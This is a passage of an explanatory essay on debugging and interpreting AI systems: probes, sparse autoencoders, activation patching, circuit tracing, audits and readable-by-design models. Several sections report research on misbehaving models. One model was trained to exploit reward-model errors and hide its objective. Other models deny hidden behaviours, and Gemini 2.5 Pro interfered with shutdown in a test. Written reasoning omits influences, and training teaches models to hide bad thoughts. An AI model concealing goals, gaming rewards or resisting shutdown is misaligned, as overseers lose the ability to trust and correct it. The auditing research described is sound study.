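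The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent to the same server for follow-up questions, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

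Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules protected users by limiting which conversations engineers could read, but this also made the failures harder to reproduce. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

Even version A is therefore a model surrounded by ordinary software, which engineers can read and test in parts. Anthropic eventually traced its three faults to a routing rule, a setting and a compiler operation. OpenAI attributed the sycophantic update to the training signals, but didn't explain which weights changed the model's behaviour or how. Researchers try to answer such questions by tracing a model's activations.

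### Repairing the fault and checking the rest

In version B, the repair depends on which part failed. A programmer can correct the eligibility rule by changing a line of code. To fix the document reader, the insurer can buy a better model, train the current one on more smudged boarding passes, or send doubtful records to a clerk. In version A, the insurer can rewrite the prompt or switch models. If it has the weights, it can also train the model further or edit it directly.

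The insurer should test a repair on more than the claim that exposed the fault. If an engineer adds "read the number 14 carefully" to version A's prompt, the customer's letter may be correct while the model still misreads 17 as 11. Testing new claims with other smudged numbers would show whether she has fixed the fault or only this one case.

A repair can also expose or create another fault, which is how Anthropic's compiler problem began. In December 2024, its engineers noticed that the most probable word piece sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. This exposed a fault the workaround had been hiding in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable pieces. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain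 batch sizes. Anthropic then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Regression tests catch such problems only if they measure the relevant behaviour. Before releasing the sycophantic update, OpenAI ran its standard tests and tried the model with a small number of users, and the results were good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, later called that decision wrong, and began adding a test for sycophancy.

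After changing version B's eligibility rule, the insurer can focus its testing on payments, because the rule affects nothing else. If it replaces the reader, it should test the new one separately and then run some complete claims through the whole system, in case other parts had come to depend on the old reader's mistakes. In version A, a change to the prompt or the weights could affect any letter, so the insurer should rerun all its test claims.

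The insurer should also compare the results claim by claim. If version A handled 950 of 1,000 claims correctly before the repair and 960 after it, the repair may have corrected 30 letters and spoiled 20. Some of those 20 errors may be due to chance, so the insurer should also run the old version twice. If about 20 letters go from correct to wrong between those two runs, the comparison gives little reason to blame the repair.

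## Inspecting a trained model from the inside

When an engineer traces a wrong refusal to version A's model, she can only send text and read text if the insurer rents the model. If she has the weights, she can also read every activation, and change one while the model runs to see how the letter changes. She can use the calculation behind gradient descent to find which inputs or weights affected the refusal most, and compare the weights before and after an update.

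None of this explains the refusal by itself. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, points out that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, and people still argue about what the worm does and why. Interpretability is the study of what a trained model computes internally, in terms people can follow. Most of its methods start from the model's activations. For each word piece in a text, a language model keeps a list of these numbers, often several thousand long, and each layer reads the lists and adds to their values.

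### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations. Suppose the insurer suspects that version A recognises delays of more than twelve hours but sometimes ignores them. The engineer writes 2,000 claims from templates, half of them with delays above the threshold, and runs the model on each. At one layer, she saves the list of activations *h* for the last word piece of the claim. She then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

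*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is close to 1 for the long delays and close to 0 for the short ones. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Finally, she tries the probe on claims that she held back.

If the probe is right 99 percent of the time, the activations at that layer contain the answer to "Is the delay long enough?" The model may still not use this answer when it writes the letter. The probe may also have picked up something else that differs between the two groups of claims, or learned to work out the answer itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested checking for the last problem by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If this second probe does almost as well, the first probe's accuracy reveals little about the model.

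A trained probe takes very little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, so a developer can run one on every claim. But training one requires labelled examples, so somebody has to know what to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

An engineer who doesn't know what to look for could examine the model's neurons, the units in each layer that each produce one activation. Researchers found early on that many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present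 at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these patterns. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability*, an essay from a company that studies the insides of models, describes the results as "features", which represent concepts, and "circuits", which combine features into algorithms. The autoencoder takes a list of activations *h*, turns it into a much longer list of features *f*, and tries to rebuild the original:

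*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) and *ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constants *b*₁ and *b*₂ to make this sum small:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …).

The first term measures how badly the copy *ĥ* matches the original. The second grows with the total strength of the features, so training pushes most of them to zero on any one input. With 4,000 activations and 64,000 features, perhaps fifty features are active at once. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which each feature is strongest and labels it, for example "late departure" or "prices in euros".

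The labels describe the autoencoder's copy of the activations, which leaves some things out. To estimate how much is lost, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, replaced one layer's activations with the copy. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. Tracing features through several layers requires several autoencoders, which may make the errors worse.

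Developers now have newer autoencoders, but an accurate reconstruction of a model's activations is useful only if it helps with some task. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that probes on a model's raw activations detected harmful requests better than probes on autoencoder features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same group moved over that year from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring its progress by experiment.

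### Replacing a value inside the network

In version B, an engineer can correct the document reader's record and rerun the parts that follow. Activation patching is the nearest equivalent inside a network. The network has no such record to correct, so she copies activations from a successful run into a failed one.

Suppose version A pays a claim with a delay of "14 hours" and refuses an otherwise identical claim that says "11 hours". The engineer measures the decision by the score the model gives to the word "pay" minus its score for "refuse". This difference is +4.0 for the first claim and −2.0 for the second. She runs the first claim and saves all the activations. Then she runs the second, overwrites the activations for one word piece at one layer with the saved ones, and lets the model finish. The share of the difference that this restores is

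(patched score − score for 11 hours) / (score for 14 hours − score for 11 hours).

She repeats this for each layer and each word piece. Some of the results might look like this:

| Activations replaced | Score | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 0% |
| Layer 5, at the number | +3.4 | 90% |
| Layer 5, at the customer's surname | −2.0 | 0% |
| Layer 20, at the number | −1.4 | 10% |
| Layer 20, at the last word piece | +3.7 | 95% |

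At layer 5, the information that decides the claim is still at the position where the customer wrote the number. By layer 20, most of it has moved to the end of the text, where the model begins its answer. Patching shows that the decision depends on the delay, whereas a probe could have shown only that the delay was present in both places.

The engineer could use the same method on a smudged boarding pass that the model misreads. If patching in early activations from a clean copy of the pass corrects the letter, the fault is probably in reading the number rather than in applying the threshold. This is stronger evidence than replacing the photograph with a typed pass, because she can see at which layer the difference starts to matter. It is weaker than correcting a record in version B, where she knows what "14.0" means in a field for hours of delay, because the activations she copied may carry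 other information from the clean pass.

### Tracing a circuit

Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a whole algorithm by patching many components and the connections between them. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 for GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The researchers traced this prediction to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word piece to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the end.

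They also found backup heads. When they disabled the heads that normally copy the name, the backups took over much of the copying. So an engineer who switches off a component and sees no change can't conclude that the model wasn't using it.

Anthropic's researchers automated much of this work in 2025. Their version of circuit tracing has five steps:

1. Train a set of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes instead of copying its activations.
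2. Run the model on one prompt and substitute the transcoders' features for the neurons, adding a correction for whatever the features miss.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one.
4. Discard the weak links and group similar features, which leaves a diagram that a person can read.
5. Test the diagram by changing features in the original model.

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their diagram of its computation ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step. But they said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each diagram also covers only one prompt, so an insurer that traced one refusal would learn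 little about the other 200,000 claims it handles each year.

### Neuron coverage

Testers who can read ordinary code often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. If none of the insurer's test claims exceeds the policy limit, the line in version B's eligibility rule that caps the payment never runs. The coverage report shows this, so the programmer adds a test claim for £400, which is above the limit.

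Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because every input goes through the same lines of multiplication and addition. *DeepXplore* (2017), which describes a tool for testing networks that classify images and other data, found that ten inputs were enough to run all of the code. It proposed neuron coverage instead. If *f*(*n*, *x*) is the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*, and *t* is a threshold, the coverage of a set of tests is

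(number of neurons with *f*(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one test *x*) / (total number of neurons).

A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks. DeepXplore searched for inputs that activated the rest, while also searching for inputs on which several networks disagreed. Other researchers soon refined this measure of neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one variant, which divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach.

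Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in 2020 whether higher neuron coverage makes a set of tests better. They added a term rewarding neuron coverage to existing methods of generating inputs that mislead a network. As coverage rose, the tests found fewer errors and looked less natural, and the network's answers were more concentrated in a few categories. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported that coverage was a poor guide to how well a network copes with slightly altered inputs.

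Running a line of code in a test is useful because the line does a particular job, which a programmer can look up. Pushing a neuron past an arbitrary threshold doesn't test any particular ability, and an image of random noise may activate many neurons that no customer's photograph would. These measures were developed with full access to the networks but without knowledge of what the neurons did. A tester gets more from access if she starts with a hypothesis, such as "the model judges the delay from the date on the hotel bill", and checks it by patching the activations at the date.

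### Audits with and without the weights

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The researchers first gave the model invented documents about 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, which many developers use to score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited the errors left out of this second stage, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

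The teams didn't know any of this and had up to three days to find the objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to elicit the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only use the model through an API and didn't find the objective.

This comparison doesn't isolate the value of access to the weights, because the three successful teams also had the training data, and one unsuccessful team is a small sample. In a follow-up, the researchers got the model to reveal its objective by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the objective was less effective. This method requires no access to the weights, only an interface that lets the customer choose which side of the conversation the model writes.

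Another case involves a fault that developers caused by accident. Researchers had found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after such training, and found that one feature had become much more active. In ordinary text, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it made such answers rarer in the retrained model. In some experiments where only a little of the training data was bad, the feature became more active before OpenAI's tests of the model's answers detected any problem.

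Inspection can also show that a repair is superficial. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. These models do badly on questions about the subject, so the training looks successful from outside. But most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

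They also compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an automated auditor find hidden behaviours. An insurer might find the "Hotel Miramar-Ostrava" trigger this way without guessing the name, but only if it had a copy of the model from before the tampering.

However, AuditBench, a set of tests that Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, gives reason to doubt that looking inside a model is usually the best method. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring a particular country or opposing the regulation of AI. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent audited the models with different tools in different trials. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools in which other language models wrote a wide variety of prompts for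 the model being audited. Some tools that had worked well by themselves didn't improve the agent's results.

This may be partly because agents are better at conducting conversations than at interpreting lists of features, which could change. Black-box tools will always have the advantage of producing examples of the bad behaviour itself, but they can find a behaviour only if one of the prompts brings it out. Shone and Dunlap also got mixed results when they used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a search for keywords or similar passages but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

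This evidence is relevant to how much access outside auditors need. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should have access to a model's weights, activations and gradients. Auditors could then search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, and retrain the model to see what it is capable of. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, training data and the company's own test results. To limit the risk of leaks, they suggested that auditors could use a restricted interface or work on the company's premises, with legal duties of confidentiality.

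AuditBench gives reason to doubt that interpretability tools will find more than a good set of prompts would. Its results don't count against giving auditors the training data, which helped the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game, or letting them retrain the model. An auditor with the weights can also still use every black-box method.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Most of the methods described so far assume that single neurons are too confusing to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that this assumption was a mistake. He had helped to establish it through his work on the early OpenAI research that presented the cat-and-car neuron and on the paper that introduced superposition.

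Cammarata now thinks that the neuron responded to something cats and cars have in common. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review report on the essay, the common element was a V shape. Cammarata blames the apparent disorder in the last layer of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools for studying it. He trained a version with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Superposition would predict that the neurons start combining unrelated things, which they didn't.

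A neuron's activation in a language model can be positive on some texts and negative on others, and each sign is called a "pole." Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 percent of neurons in a language model as interpretable by its most generous measure.

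The difference depends partly on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that, during training, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of texts might call the neuron polysemantic, while an observer who had watched it develop would see one job that had spread. Cammarata calls this spreading recursive generalisation. He also says his percentages depend on where he sets the thresholds, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

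*Media Monitor* reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on estimating failure rates from a network's internal structure, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

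Potts's first point has weakened since then. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports experiments from Goodfire on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each word piece, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and gave it to a second model, which predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A neuron for Colorado seldom fires on a random passage, so a rough description is enough. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

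Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view by looking at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Looking only at what makes it fire, one might conclude that it has two unrelated roles. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

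Hilton's objection is harder to answer, and it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, because an engineer can understand most neurons individually and still not understand what they do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per word piece to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number it needed was about twenty times as high. To explain version A's refusal, an engineer would have to work out how thousands of readable neurons acted together, and their number would probably grow if the insurer bought a larger model.

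All these results come from open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to those companies' unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably carries over. If it does, the main gain for developers may be speed, because they could begin studying a model without first training a sparse autoencoder. According to the summary of Cammarata's essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), a sparse autoencoder's features are mostly copies of existing neurons.

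### Written reasoning

Some companies show customers the chain of thought that a model writes before it answers. An insurer that rents version A may have no other information about how the model reached a decision. The chain of thought is in plain English, so a clerk can read it without the tools described above.

Reading a model's written reasoning is often useful. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had interfered with attempts to shut it down during a test, which some people had taken as a sign of self-preservation. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. The interference stopped when they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, so they didn't have to examine any activations.

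However, the reasoning is text that the model has learned to produce, and it may not describe the computation that determined the answer. Anthropic used circuit tracing to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead describes the school method of carrying the one.

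A model's written reasoning may also leave out something that influenced its answer. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints to the answers into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The method is still a good way to check reasoning, because the researchers knew from the changed answers that the hint had influenced them.

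Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. As Henry notes, OpenAI found that penalising a model for bad thoughts in its reasoning teaches it to hide them. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, and mentions fall by half. Only by checking the work itself can the developer tell whether the model is taking fewer shortcuts or just mentioning fewer of them.

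An insurer can therefore draw hypotheses from version A's reasoning and test them from outside. If the model writes that it refused a claim because the flight was only eleven hours late, the engineer can change the delay to fourteen hours and resubmit the claim. If the model still refuses, the delay wasn't the only reason.

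## Systems built to be readable, and what that costs

Probes, patching and circuit tracing are used to study models that weren't designed to be readable. A developer can instead restrict a model's design from the start so that people can understand it. Most developers of leading models don't do this, and the usual defence is that such restrictions would make the models less accurate.

### The argument from accuracy

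The argument for opaque models has three premises:

1. More accurate models serve users better.
2. Training without restrictions on a model's form gives the most accurate models.
3. Models trained this way are opaque.

If all three are true, the models that serve users best are opaque. Suppose a readable assistant that handles claims wrongly refuses 4 percent of valid ones, and an opaque assistant wrongly refuses 2 percent. For every 10,000 valid claims, the readable assistant would leave 200 more customers to pay their own hotel bills, even if it explained each refusal clearly.

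Premise 2 is partly a matter of logic. An unrestricted search could find any readable model, so the best model overall is at least as accurate as the best readable one. But we can't tell from logic alone how large the gap is, or whether training will find the best model.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as a person's age. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. An algorithm called CORELS produced this alternative:

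- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and false predictions. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

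(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by reducing the error by at least one percentage point.

Matching COMPAS, however, is weak evidence that a readable model can match a neural network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could follow it if its owner published it. Her other evidence is more relevant. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, and a readable model did just as well. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

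Readable models can also lose less accuracy in use when they need fewer inputs. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the answers on a form with 130 questions, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. A form that asks only for age, sex and prior offences will contain errors far less often.

Rudin explains these results by arguing that many different models usually fit limited data about equally well, and that a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. This explanation is plausible for a table of data about defendants, but less so for language, where no simple model comes close to the best accuracy. She also admits that readable models take more work, because experts have to decide what counts as readable and the search for the best model can be computationally hard.

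Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off and methods that used more computation overtook these programs. Sutton sees this pattern in chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, in Go about twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

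Rudin's and Sutton's arguments conflict less than they seem to. Rudin's applies to problems like Version B's eligibility rule, which works on a short record, and Sutton's to problems like its document reader, which works on photographs. Sutton also argues against knowledge that people put in by hand, not against readability itself. CORELS used a computer search to find its rules, and people can still read them.

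### Concept bottlenecks

Some researchers try to make neural networks readable by forcing them to use concepts that people have named. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, one network *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concept scores, and a second part *f* computes the answer *y* from those scores alone:

*c* = *g*(*x*) and *y* = *f*(*c*).

Developers can train both parts together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A larger λ makes the concept scores match their labels more closely, but sometimes makes the answer less accurate.

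A claims model of this kind might give a score of 0.2 to "delay exceeds the threshold", 0.97 to "bill is from a hotel" and 0.95 to "dates match", and then refuse the claim. A clerk who sees that the flight left fourteen hours late can change the 0.2 to 1 and recompute the decision with *f*. An engineer can correct version B's record in the same way.

Koh and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy depended on the task. Their model was about as good as an ordinary network at grading arthritis in knee X-rays, but between two and three percentage points less accurate at naming bird species. The training data also needs a label for every concept in every example. If the insurer wants twenty concepts and has 10,000 training claims, its clerks have to make 200,000 judgements.

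The concept scores may also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call leakage. For example, training might lead *g* to give "delay exceeds the threshold" a score of 0.91 when the bill is in euros and 0.93 when it is in pounds, because *f* can use the difference. The model's decisions would then depend on the currency, although none of the named concepts covers it. A clerk who changed the score to 1 would erase the information about currency and might make the decision worse.

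In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed how much information can leak through concept scores. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contained neither digit. The model still did much better than guessing because the scores carried other information about the images. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes most of this hidden information, but the model then loses accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Version B's eligibility rule avoids the problem because a programmer wrote it, and no training process adjusted it to pick up signals from the reader.

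### Language models with named concepts

Guide Labs has built a bottleneck of this kind into a language model with 8 billion weights. The company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a "concept module" through which every prediction must pass. According to its February 2026 release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, users can trace each word piece the model writes to the input, to named concepts and to the model's training data.

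Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion word pieces and reports that it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the bottleneck reduces performance, because those models differ from Steerling-8B in other ways. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses that loss more directly. The company trained models over a thousandfold range of computation and describes the loss as fixed regardless of scale. Four measures of readability improved as the models grew, including how accurately the models detected concepts. An independent check would require training the same model with and without the bottleneck, but Guide Labs left the training code out of its public release.

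A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, questions whether the named concepts determine the model's decisions. Its author suspects that Guide Labs trained the concept scores to match human labels, which could make a model look readable without making it so. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) offers a partial answer. When the model began to produce instructions for an explosive device, the company found the concepts behind the output and suppressed them, and the output changed. This is evidence that the concepts affect the output, but each one could still represent more than its label describes, as in the euros example. The software also adds a small correction term to what the concepts reproduce.

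In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) announced a platform built on a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions. Guide Labs launched the platform in June as an invitation-only research preview.

### Networks with most of their weights removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a network's own calculations simple enough to follow, without naming any concepts in advance. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models. In an ordinary one, nearly every weight is in use, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

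They then chose twenty simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about sixteen times smaller than the equivalent circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall accuracy.

A Python programmer can begin a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark but must end it with the same kind. One model uses nine connections to choose the matching mark. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first flags it as a quotation mark, and the sign of the second shows which kind it is. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first number to locate the opening mark and copies the second, whose sign determines the closing mark.

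Understanding a circuit also helped the researchers predict failures. Another model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. If version A costs the insurer a penny per claim, 200,000 claims a year cost £2,000. At the same ratio, a sparse model would cost between £200,000 and £2 million a year. Gao and colleagues haven't got beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. Even in the small models, each of three circuits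 took about a day of a researcher's work to explain.

They therefore propose using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became more likely to write the other type. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain many of the sparse models' remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. However, if most neurons in ordinary models already have one main job, as Cammarata argues, developers have less reason to accept the drawbacks of sparsity.

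### Proposals for powerful AI made of readable parts

Some people concerned about the risks of advanced AI want to build powerful systems from parts that people understand. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI company Conjecture, calls any computation "Magic" if it works without anyone knowing how. It says developers should use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is. Conjecture wants systems that succeed at tasks such as chess in the way that people do, so that their abilities stay within human limits and they fail in familiar ways. As a test, the proposal says a developer should be able to replace a person in an organisation with such a system without much changing.

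Conjecture concedes that this is a slower path to powerful AI. It gives the example of chess, where AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is a stronger program than Deep Blue, which took a lot of specialised human work. The company published few technical details, so it is hard to judge whether the plan would work. Understanding a system would also not be enough to keep it within human limits. Connor Leahy, who led the company, said in an interview that he expected someone could make such a system superhuman just by changing some variables, and that the case for its safety would then fail.

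In Eric Drexler's open agency model, also from 2023, some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and further systems carry out limited tasks and report back. Each system may be a black box, but people can read the plans and criticisms that pass between them. One objection is that the plans may leave out what matters, or the critics may share the planners' mistakes. Drexler's answer is to use systems with different training and tasks, which makes shared mistakes and collusion less likely but doesn't rule them out.

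Segerie and Gédéon (2024), in *Constructability*, go further and propose replacing most of the trained network with ordinary code. Language models would write the code as a series of pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before accepting. Reviewers could see what each change does, test each part and remove any they don't like. They point to Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020. Over ten versions, its rating rose by more than 700 points, a huge improvement, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines.

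They tested part of the idea on photographs of flowers, mostly daisies. A daisy has a flower head, a leaf and a stem, and the head has petals and a disk. They cut the photographs into segments, sorted them, and trained a tiny network to recognise each of the four simplest parts. Two even smaller networks combined the results.

The system classified 76 percent of the photographs correctly, in a set where half showed the flower. An ordinary network with under 1,000 weights classified 92 percent correctly, so the readable system made three times as many errors. The readable system also used more weights, about 3,900 in total, with 960 in each of the four part detectors and the rest in the two combining networks.

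Replacing the petal detector with one trained from a different random start on slightly different data didn't noticeably reduce the accuracy of the flower-head detector. This is an advantage over the captioning system described earlier, where better parts sometimes gave worse captions, but one swap in one small system doesn't show that larger ones would behave the same way. Segerie and Gédéon also had to sort the image segments by hand because the AI models they tried were too unreliable, so the prototype didn't test the automatic process they propose.

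They reply to Sutton that his lesson favours computation and search, not deep learning in particular, and that a language model writing millions of lines of code uses plenty of both. This seems fair, but Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are too complex for people to build in, and dividing daisies into petals and stems is the kind of content he means. The search would have to find good divisions by itself, including ones that nobody has a word for, and those might be hard to read.

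Size can also make a readable system hard to review. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that a person who learned one concept a minute for twenty years would have about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, these concepts would take 100 million lines, roughly the size of macOS. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need about 280 working years to read them once.

The code might also be misleading. A commenter on their post mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide harmful behaviour in code that looks innocent. If a hidden trick can look like an ordinary mistake, reviewers can be sure of catching it only if they catch every mistake. Segerie and Gédéon would confine the code-writing AI to a laboratory and test its work in simulations, but they assume that deliberate deception by the AI is a minor problem.

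Language models have become far better at programming since 2024, which removes one of the main doubts about the plan. But developers have mostly used them to write ordinary software faster, and the leading AI systems are still large trained networks.

### A scheduling rule that Google can read

Google has used AI to find readable code for at least one important task. Its data centres run a scheduler called Borg, which assigns each computing job to a machine. A bad assignment may leave a machine with free processors but no free memory, so it can't take more jobs. *AlphaEvolve*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes how a system of the same name found a better rule for assigning jobs. Language models repeatedly rewrote Borg's existing rule, and a simulator scored each version on past workloads.

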